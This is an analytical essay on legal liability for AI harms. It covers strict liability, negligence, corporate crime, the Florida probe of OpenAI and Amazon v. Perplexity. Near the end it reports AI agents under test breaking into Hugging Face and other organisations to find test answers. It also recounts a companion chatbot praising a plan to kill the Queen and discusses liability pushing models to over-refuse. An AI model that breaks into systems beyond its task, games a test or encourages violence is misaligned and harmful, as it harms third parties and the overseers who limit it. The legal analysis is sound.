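There is one disaster for every 1,000 warning accidents, so the developer should pay a thousandth of the $1tn, or $1bn, for each warning accident. The rarer these accidents are, the larger each award has to be, and at some point the developer cannot pay that either. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if companies expect few warning accidents. He also sees a danger that companies would learn to prevent them without making a catastrophe much less likely.

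### Juries and the Constitution

Someone has to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If the jury in the first example had settled on 1 in 1,000, the charge would have been $1bn, and at 1 in 100,000 it would have been $10m. Experts on advanced AI could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. He adds that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it, since the jury knows how the system failed and hears experts from both sides. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation, but a regulator can apply one estimate to the whole industry, while two juries might order two companies to pay very different amounts for the same risk.

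Existing law is a bigger obstacle, because courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, or something close to it, which rules them out for careful developers. Weil thinks state courts could drop this requirement, but he considers legislation more likely.

The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards much more than nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. In the clinical trial example, Weil wants to charge $2bn when compensatory damages are $10m, a ratio of 200 to 1. Nine times the compensatory damages would be $90m. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court also barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people who are not part of the lawsuit, which would exclude nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

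The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). The Court upheld $10m in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because TXO's scheme could have done far more harm. The main opinion's example was a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. But TXO had acted in bad faith, so the case offers little support for punitive damages against a company that took every care.

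Legislation cannot remove a constitutional limit, so a legislature might do better to have the state collect the charge as a civil penalty. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply, but state collection would also avoid paying each participant 200 times what he or she lost.

### A developer that could not pay for the disaster

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is weakest against the catastrophes that most worry its supporters, because a developer that cannot pay for a disaster gains little by making it less likely. His example is a developer worth $5bn whose model could cause $200bn of harm. The last column of the table shows the developer's expected loss under strict liability plus the cost of each safety programme, assuming the developer pays for safety out of income.

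| Safety programme | Cost ($m) | Chance of disaster | Expected harm ($m) | Developer's total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 205 |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic safety programme, even though society would want the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan proposes negligence instead, because a developer that adopts a better programme might then persuade a jury that it took reasonable care and owe nothing.

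His figures support this only in part. If a court accepts the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will adopt it, because spending $50m to escape liability costs less than the $60m total for the basic programme. But under the Hand formula, reasonable care means the comprehensive programme, because its extra $150m removes $800m of expected harm. If the court requires that programme, escaping liability would cost the developer $200m, so it will choose the basic programme instead. Because it never expects to lose more than $100m, no rule that applies only after the disaster will make it spend $200m.

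Weil's charge could lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme instead. If a warning accident were certain to come first and the jury estimated the odds correctly, the developer would expect to pay about $2,010m with the basic programme and $400m with the comprehensive one. These figures ignore the small chance that the developer also loses everything in the disaster.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill has no such charge, and its thresholds exclude most small accidents that might serve as warnings. It would still affect the largest AI companies, which could pay for a disaster costing a few billion dollars, but it has the weakness Ramakrishnan identifies when a disaster costs trillions.

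### What happens to useful answers

Strict liability may also make AI less useful. Weil gives the usual answer, that the state can subsidise benefits the developer cannot charge for.

Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy does not influence the small decisions that determine how a chatbot behaves, such as how freely it should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses such an answer to harm himself will make its model refuse far too often, even if the developer has a large grant. Only a subsidy for that particular kind of answer would help, and no legislature is likely to create one.

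This objection to making developers pay for every misuse is convincing, but it is much weaker when a model steals money or encourages a teenager to kill himself, because there is no useful behaviour to lose. In such cases Ramakrishnan's view is close to the other side's. He would let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour without further proof, and he is open to a narrow form of strict liability. Under the first rule, which he prefers, the developer could still defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

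### One rule or several

In *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue against looking for a single rule. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or rules made by legislatures, depending on the use and the type of harm. They also argue that a court can judge whether a company's conduct or design was reasonable without knowing what happened inside the model. They therefore disagree with scholars who doubt that tort law can cope with AI because nobody can see how a system reaches its outputs. The jury in *Benavides* made a similar judgment when it blamed Tesla for Autopilot's design.

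Their approach needs some principle for matching rules to uses, especially when one general-purpose model can give medical advice, write code and pick shares. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), suggests one. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault, on three conditions:

- The company can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.
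- Customers will not protect themselves, partly because health insurers do not charge more to people who use risky AI products.
- The remaining accidents are separate events, so insurers can spread their cost.

Investment advice fails the last condition because a market crash hurts everybody at once. A catastrophe seems to fail it too. Logue's test therefore supports strict liability for everyday injuries, while the Future of Life Institute would reserve strict liability for harm on a huge scale.

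In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) opposes blanket strict liability for AI because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. He thinks negligence and product liability will cope better than critics expect. He would address potential catastrophes with activity-specific legislation and leave most other gaps to insurance. Weil's proposal for frontier AI is not a blanket rule either, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest.

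Henderson's most fundamental objection is that no theory of tort law justifies special treatment for victims of AI. If a careful courier and a careful robot each break a cyclist's leg, it seems odd to compensate only the cyclist hurt by the robot. But legislatures have drawn this kind of distinction before. Under Britain's insurance rule for self-driving cars, victims don't have to prove fault, while someone hit by an ordinary car must prove that the driver was careless.

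### Can existing law do the job?

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to new statutes more than to strict liability. He writes that early lifts frightened the public and prompted a mass of detailed laws. Many American states, for example, banned anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. He says ordinary negligence law was already dealing with lift accidents.

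Courts already have several options when nobody can identify the fault in an AI system. They can leave the loss with the victim, who may have private insurance, or presume carelessness if that kind of accident normally happens only through carelessness. They can also extend true strict liability to physical injuries from AI, which Dickinson calls a viable path.

Another option that he describes, from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, compares an AI system with everyone who does the same task. It counts as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average. Suppose human drivers cause four accidents per million miles and cover 90% of the distance, while a driving system causes one and covers the rest. The average is

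(0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 1) = 3.7

so the system passes easily and its victims get nothing. If the system later covers 90% of the distance, the average falls to 1.3, and a rival that causes two accidents per million miles fails. The standard gets stricter as safer machines take over.

Weil objects to relying on the courts mainly because they can announce a rule only after somebody has been hurt. Companies decide today how much to spend on safety, based on the liability they expect, and a legislature can tell them the rule in advance.

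American judges may soon have more guidance from the American Law Institute, which publishes the *Restatements*. In October 2024 it approved a project on principles for AI liability based on existing tort law. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld lead the project, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) warns that treating every failed safeguard as a malfunction would impose a "perfection tax" by penalising companies for installing safeguards. A rule that makes a developer pay for the harm whether or not it had installed a safeguard would avoid this problem.

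### Open-weight models and small developers

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical parameters that make it work, so anyone can download, alter and run the model. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them.

Weil would hold a developer liable for some of the consequences of releasing a model openly. If terrorists adapted one of Meta's open models to build a biological weapon, he thinks Meta could plausibly be liable. But if the release helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and OpenAI then rushed out an unsafe model in response, no court would hold Meta liable. He accepts that open release may need some direct regulation for this reason.

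Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability could encourage companies to release their models openly. A company that hosts its model keeps logs that might link it to a cyberattack, whereas a victim may never prove which downloaded model the attacker used. Under negligence, a court can treat a needlessly risky form of release as careless, but it can also count the benefits of open release, such as helping defenders find security flaws and letting outside researchers study the model. He would allow claims against a developer that published a model without any safety training. He is less sure about cases where somebody else removed the safeguards, because liability might then make open development unaffordable.

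Abraham and Sharkey's approach would allow a separate rule for models that are free to download. Henderson's would leave most of these models under negligence and product liability, with special legislation for any that could cause a catastrophe. Dickinson's default is the ordinary duty of reasonable care, which would apply to a student who publishes a model as well as to Meta.

One of Dickinson's main reasons for opposing new statutes is that they would put small developers at a disadvantage, since large companies have more influence over the drafting and can more easily afford to comply. The law scholar Kevin Frazier makes a similar complaint about differing state liability rules, which Weil (2025) tries to answer in *The Case for AI Liability*. Under Weil's proposal, a small company with a harmless model would owe little, while one with a dangerous model would have to find an insurer willing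 to cover it. The approaches of Henderson and of Abraham and Sharkey would also spare small makers of low-risk products from strict liability.

The Future of Life Institute's bill protects small companies more directly. It applies only to developers that have carried out a training run of more than a set number of calculations, provisionally 10²⁶, and to companies under the same management. Businesses that build on a frontier model are exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to pass its liability on to them. Its rule for open weights is stricter. The developer is liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe in the five years after release, even if the cause is a model someone else derived from the original. The time limit makes the risk easier to insure, but copies of the model will still be in circulation after the five years end.

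## When can harm caused by an AI system be a crime?

A company can owe damages for an accident that was nobody's fault, but most crimes require a guilty mind, so prosecutors have to show that someone who works there had one. How senior that person must be varies by country.

### How a company commits a crime

US federal courts have the broadest rule, called respondeat superior. If an employee commits a crime in the course of her job and at least partly to benefit the company, the company has committed it too. This applies even if she is junior or broke company rules. The Supreme Court accepted the rule in 1909, in a case about a railway that had given illegal discounts to a sugar refiner. Many states have narrower rules. For serious crimes, the Model Penal Code, a template that state legislatures have drawn on, generally makes a company liable only if its board or a senior manager took part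 in the crime or recklessly tolerated it.

English courts traditionally looked for a guilty person at the very top of a company, its "directing mind and will". In 1971 Tesco escaped conviction over a misleading price on washing powder because the person at fault managed only one of its hundreds of shops. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the manslaughter case against its owner collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty.

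Parliament has since loosened the rule twice. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it ran its activities caused a death, this was a gross breach of a duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in the breach. Prosecutors don't need a guilty individual. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes a company guilty of fraud and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within their authority. The government drafted its 2025 Crime and Policing Bill to extend that rule to every crime.

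Corporate manslaughter suits a large AI developer better than the other rules, because it can cover a death that happened after one team saw a fault and another approved the release. However, it applies only if the company owed the victim a duty of care, which the UK taskforce thinks unlikely when someone uses a general-purpose model in an unforeseeable way. In 1987, a US federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees of a bank knew, but later courts have been reluctant to find that a company had a guilty intention when no single employee did.

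### The president and the rats

Some offences have no mental element. In the early 1970s, US food inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, and found signs of rodents again on a later visit. The company pleaded guilty, but its president, John Park, went to trial. He said he had asked his staff to deal with the problem and could have done nothing more useful.

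In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he meant any harm or knew about the rats. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined only $250, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg producer to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

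The *Park* doctrine depends on a statute that defines exactly what must not happen. Selling contaminated food, for example, is an offence whatever the seller knew or intended. No American statute makes it a crime simply to release a chatbot that gives dangerous answers, so prosecutors cannot use *Park* against the head of an AI company until a legislature defines a comparable offence.

### When nobody meant it

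Apart from corporate manslaughter and offences like Park's, all these rules attribute a person's guilty mind to the company. In an AI accident, there may be no guilty mind to attribute. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through freelance websites to do the physical work. The user is horrified. The hired workers may know nothing about the scheme, and the agent cannot have criminal intent. Krook concludes that the developer isn't liable either, because it did not foresee the crime.

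That is right for crimes that require intent, but a developer might still be guilty of a crime with a less demanding mental element.

Knowledge usually means being practically certain that the harm will follow. Carmakers are nearly certain that people will die in their cars, but courts do not treat this statistical certainty as knowledge that a particular person will die. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users can be just as certain that somebody will come to harm after using it, so a prosecutor would need something more specific, such as a test showing that the system failed every time in a situation that was bound to occur.

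Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and the nearest precedent is the prosecution of Ford over its Pinto. In August 1978, three teenagers died in Indiana when a van hit their Pinto from behind and the fuel caught fire. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. Because the law they relied on was so new, they had to prove that Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or fix the cars during the 41 days before the crash. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents, and the jury acquitted the company in 1980. Prosecutors of an AI developer would want similar evidence, such as safety test results, staff warnings, and a message from the manager who read them and released the model anyway. They would also have to show that the risk was unjustified, and the developer could respond by pointing to the model's benefits.

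Criminal negligence does not require awareness of the risk, so it seems to cover a developer that never ran the tests, but English case law could make such a prosecution difficult. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of an optometrist who had failed to examine a boy's eyes properly and so missed the condition that killed him. The court held that a jury had to consider what a reasonable person with her actual knowledge would have foreseen, not what a proper examination would have revealed. A developer could similarly argue that, without the tests, it had no sign that anyone might die.

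### The German debate on permitted risk

Germany does not convict companies of crimes, though it can fine them, so its lawyers concentrate on negligence by the people who develop or use an AI system. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) considers whether the doctrine of permitted risk could leave nobody liable. Under this doctrine, a person who takes proper precautions in a useful but dangerous activity is not negligent merely because some danger remains. This is why selling cars is not a crime, even though everyone knows that some buyers will die in them.

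Applying the doctrine to AI would protect careful engineers from prosecution for accidents they could not prevent. But society has had a century to decide which risks of driving it accepts and what precautions it expects, and nobody has settled either question for a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers. Until somebody does, a court would have to decide after a death whether the public had accepted the risk.

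German courts have been willing to convict managers who kept selling a product after learning it was dangerous. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice largely upheld convictions over a leather spray that gave some users serious breathing problems. The managers had received reports of illness but decided against a recall. Scientists never identified the harmful ingredient, but the court thought it enough that nothing except the spray could explain the illnesses. Prosecutors could use the same reasoning against an AI company when nobody can explain why its model behaved as it did. Like the defamation claims against Google, such a case would depend on what the company did after the first complaints.

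### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee and wounded at least five others. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Reporters reviewed 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, sent from March 2024 until minutes before the shooting, according to Orlando Weekly. In the final hours he asked when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026).

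Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026. His legal theory is that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said.

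OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

Uthmeier's comparison leaves out what the imaginary person knew. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busiest would have committed no crime unless she understood why he was asking. Since ChatGPT is not a person, the state has to show that someone on OpenAI's staff had a guilty mind. Prosecutors accordingly subpoenaed a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT and charts of OpenAI's management on three dates, including the day of the shooting, along with policies on threats and on reporting crimes to the police.

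### Does aiding a crime require knowing the plan?

Under Florida's standard jury instructions, a helper is guilty of a crime only if they had a "conscious intent" that it be done and said or did something meant to bring it about. English law likewise requires an accomplice to intend to assist or encourage the crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing an accomplice's further crime is only evidence of that intent. Krook suggests that foresight can be enough, but relies on older cases whose rule *Jogee* rejected.

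An accomplice does not have to know every detail of the crime. In a 1978 case, the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had guided terrorists to a pub in Northern Ireland. He knew that these particular men were going to attack it, but not whether they planned to shoot or to use a bomb. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about an attack on an Istanbul nightclub, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided the attackers merely by knowing that members of Islamic State used their sites. Florida would therefore have to prove more than that OpenAI knew some of its users were planning violence.

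Encouragement is the easier half of the offence to find in a chat log. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, that he meant to assassinate the Queen. Sarai replied, "That's very wise." He later broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. Krook notes that English courts require very little encouragement, and cites a 1997 judgment that saying "oh goody" to a man who announces he will kill his wife would be enough. Krook thinks a human who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty. The judge who sentenced Chail did not decide whether the chatbot or its maker was guilty.

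The case against a company would change if its staff had read a user's messages, because they would then know something about that particular person. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier and that employees had discussed telling the police. Even with such knowledge, staying silent is not normally aiding, because in most legal systems it is not a crime to fail to report a stranger. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the company had understood the threat and kept answering the user's questions.

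### The civil suits and the duty to warn

Victims who sue for negligence do not have to prove that OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, is suing OpenAI for negligence and Ikner for battery and wrongful death in the federal case *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. She argues that ChatGPT fed Ikner's delusions and that OpenAI should have built it to alert someone when police might need to investigate. A survivor filed a separate federal suit in August 2026, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

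OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. In September 2026 it argued that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360 reported. It also argues that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). OpenAI also relies on free speech, which the widow says cannot protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

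American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, with exceptions for special relationships. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. A chatbot company usually knows far less about a user than a therapist knows about a patient, though it may have 13,000 messages from a single user.

Uthmeier thinks that Ikner's questions should at least have triggered an alert to the police. The trouble with automatic alerts is that attackers are extremely rare. Suppose ten of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and the software spots all ten but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged user was really an attacker would be

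10 ÷ 10,010 ≈ 0.1%

A company could assign trained staff to review the flagged conversations and pass on only the worst. This would cost money and reduce users' privacy, but it is a specific precaution that a court could weigh under the Hand formula. It would also mean that someone at the company could know about the plan, which would make a later prosecution easier.

Uthmeier filed the state's own civil suit against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, separately from the victims' cases. A federal judge returned the suit's consumer-protection claims to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In September the state filed again, seeking to stop OpenAI from developing its technology (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

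### A proposed Florida offence

Uthmeier has acknowledged that existing law may not be enough. On 8 September 2026 he called for criminal penalties against companies whose AI takes part in a crime. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, the proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training or safety settings. A court could impose heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor, and could suspend the company's business in the state. His reason is that companies design, control and profit from these chatbots, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*.

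The wording will determine whether this reform is modest or drastic. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not release the full text, and Perry reports that nobody had yet drafted it. If "takes part" means only that a criminal used the system, a firm could be guilty because a burglar asked its chatbot for directions. If prosecutors must also prove that managers knew of the danger and ignored it, the new offence would add little to the law on recklessness except a clearer way to convict the company.

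Lawmakers are unlikely to consider the proposal before the regular session that begins in March 2027. The criminal investigation continues. In September Uthmeier said his office was examining what executives knew and intended, and by December 2026 he had not announced any charges against OpenAI.

### Punishing the AI itself

If the guilty mind is missing, one response is to treat the AI system as the offender. The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy set out three models in 2010:

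- The AI is an innocent agent, and the person who used it to commit the crime is guilty. Krook's example of an innocent agent is the wife of a man named Saunders, who gave her a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. A court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife.
- The programmer or user did not intend the crime, but it was a natural and probable consequence of what they did and they should have foreseen it.
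- The AI is guilty itself, because it carried out the act and had information that amounts to knowledge. Courts could punish it by switching it off for a time or deleting it.

The first two models still need a human at fault, so only the third, which punishes the AI system itself, would fill the gap. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that convicting an AI system might express the community's condemnation and give developers a reason to prevent such crimes. They also accept that the law already punishes companies, which have no minds either. But they reject the idea because it would be expensive and confusing, and would mean treating the system as a legal person, while more limited changes could achieve most of the same benefits. They prefer somewhat wider criminal offences for the people who build and run AI, together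 with civil liability for a person whom the law makes responsible for each system in advance.

The comparison with companies shows the main weakness of the third model. A fine takes money from a company's shareholders, who can replace the managers. Deleting a copy of an AI model costs its developer almost nothing, unless the court orders the developer to delete every copy, which would really punish the developer. Legislators show little enthusiasm for the idea. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, for example, would declare that an AI system cannot bear fault and would void any attempt to blame it alone.

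### Strict offences for developers

Krook finds punishing AI unsatisfactory. He instead proposes a strict liability offence, one with no mental element, for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Anyone who deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards would commit a separate offence that requires intent.

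A strict offence of causing public harm would have the same appeal as the offence in *Park*. Executives who can go to prison for a result have a reason to ask awkward questions about it, and cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant. But Park could have had the warehouse cleaned, and inspectors knew what a clean warehouse looked like. No developer knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so the offence would punish some people who had done everything possible. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by criminalising a specific failure instead, such as releasing a model without a required test. Kızılırmak discusses a similar idea for Germany, in which putting a dangerous product on the market would itself be an offence of endangerment.

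### What a conviction adds to damages

Companies can treat damages as a cost of doing business and insure against them, and the employees who made the decision rarely pay. But a company cannot serve a manager's prison sentence. A conviction also publicly condemns the conduct, and prosecution does not depend on a victim who can afford to sue.

The fines themselves often add little. In 2020 the power company Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its neglected power lines started a wildfire in California. It paid a fine of about $3.5m, the legal maximum, or

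$3.5m ÷ 84 ≈ $42,000

for each death. Nobody went to prison. The company had already agreed to a settlement worth $13.5bn with the victims of that fire and others, so the civil claims cost it several thousand times as much.

The stigma of a criminal conviction can also do too much damage. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, convicted in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, gave up its licences and collapsed. It had about 28,000 employees in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Prosecutors who remember Andersen may hesitate to charge an AI company whose models are used in hospitals and banks.

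The objection that criminal liability without fault is unfair applies mainly to individuals. Giving a careful engineer a criminal record is harder to justify than making a careful company pay for the harm it causes, as strict civil liability does. Fining a company that was not at fault is less troubling, although its shareholders and staff did nothing wrong either.

### What happens to incident reports

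Much of what AI developers know about failures comes from their own staff, who notice odd behaviour and write it down. In a criminal case for recklessness, those notes are the best evidence against the company and perhaps against the person who wrote them.

Suppose an engineer's report on a near miss would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, but would raise her chance of prosecution by one in a thousand. If she would pay $1m to avoid a prosecution, writing the report costs her

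$1m ÷ 1,000 = $1,000

An employee who reports a problem in writing bears the risk of prosecution while other people get the benefit, so she may mention it in conversation instead. Lawyers can make this worse by telling staff to put as little as possible in writing. Civil lawsuits also discourage written reports, but less strongly, because the company normally pays the damages.

Aviation provides some evidence that fear of punishment discourages people from reporting safety problems. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports by pilots and air traffic controllers confidential and protected those who made them from punishment. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Some of the increase probably came from the publicity and a new duty to report, but fear of punishment had very likely discouraged some reports before the law.

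The Danish approach protects people who report promptly, but still penalizes those who fail to report and allows prosecution for serious misconduct. A similar rule for AI would protect the engineer who wrote down her near miss and make it riskier for her manager to hide it. Cruise's false report about the dragged pedestrian would still have been a crime under that rule.

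## Were the 2026 break-ins by AI agents accidents or crimes?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then reported that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

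The Hugging Face break-in is a clearer test of the legal categories than a car crash or a suicide, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, and no driver or customer was using them when they caused the harm. If one of its employees had done the same thing by hand, few people would doubt that it was a crime.

### What the hacking statute requires

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information from it. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. One part of the Act covers recklessly causing damage, but only after an intentional break-in, so a person who gets in by accident has not committed that offence, however reckless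 they were.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that nobody at the AI companies told the agents to hack anyone. In the nearest precedent, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread much faster than he had expected and crashed thousands of computers. He argued that he had not meant to do any damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. That intent seems to be missing in OpenAI's case, since its staff had asked their agents to pass a test.

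On 30 September 2026 Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in, they would read like a criminal indictment that included a confession. Federal courts would normally hold OpenAI guilty of such an employee's crime too. But the substitution adds a person who meant to break in, and prosecutors have no such person. Ohm accepts this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports his view that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human beings, could limit the use of hacking laws.

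Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. He also doubted that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. That second doubt is less persuasive, because Congress could punish people who recklessly release any program that breaks into computers. Such a law would cover a careless programmer like Morris as well as a careless AI company.

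At a congressional hearing in September, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish someone who lawfully created a model that a criminal then altered. The second point is a fair defence of developers who publish their models, but no criminal had altered OpenAI's agents. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said his department would investigate anyone in the AI business who broke the criminal law. When ABC News published its report on 24 September, the FBI had not announced any investigation.

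### Is a second break-in still a surprise?

Elimu Kajunju, a cybersecurity and AI lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company could credibly say it hadn't known its agents might do this. He argues that a company that carries on after a second, third or fourth break-in is at least acting knowingly.

The difficulty is what the company knows. Suppose each test carries a 1% chance that the agents will break into somebody's computers, and a company runs 300 tests a year. The chance of at least one break-in is

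1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The company can be nearly sure that its agents will break into someone's computers without knowing which test will lead to the break-in or whose computers they will enter. Courts would not treat that statistical certainty as knowledge, just as they do not when a carmaker can predict that some people will die in crashes involving its cars. Kajunju's argument therefore supports a finding of recklessness much better than one of knowledge or intent, and the CFAA does not punish reckless access.

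The case for treating a break-in as a crime gets stronger as the warning gets more specific. American courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact if he thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness. An engineer who saw signs that agents had left the test environment, and let the test run on without checking, would come close to wilful blindness. California alleges that OpenAI ignored such signs in the weeks before the break-in (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), but no court has tested the allegation.

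The argument also applies only to tests that a company ran after it learned of the danger. A break-in that the company later finds in old records isn't a second offence just because it was discovered second.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Even without a guilty mind, somebody must have carried out the act of getting in. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered who that is when an AI agent gets in. The AI company Perplexity has a browser called Comet, whose agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. Amazon objected and sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California statute. In March a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban.

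The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' statement that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". In their view, the shopper had therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could lead to ordinary people being prosecuted for using agents. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

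The judges relied on the fact that the Assistant sends pictures of the shopper's screen to Perplexity, which sends instructions back to the shopper's computer, and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the company itself might be gaining access if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. The ruling was preliminary, and the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

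No shopper was directing the agents that got into Hugging Face. OpenAI set their task, so if an agent is a tool, OpenAI is the only possible user. The decision therefore makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that only the agents broke in, but it doesn't settle what the company meant to do. A man who accidentally drills through a shared wall while putting up a shelf has damaged his neighbour's flat with his own drill, but he isn't a vandal, because he didn't mean to damage it.

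| What happens | Who gains access if the agent is a tool | Did they intend unauthorised access? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief tells an agent to break into a bank | The thief | Yes |
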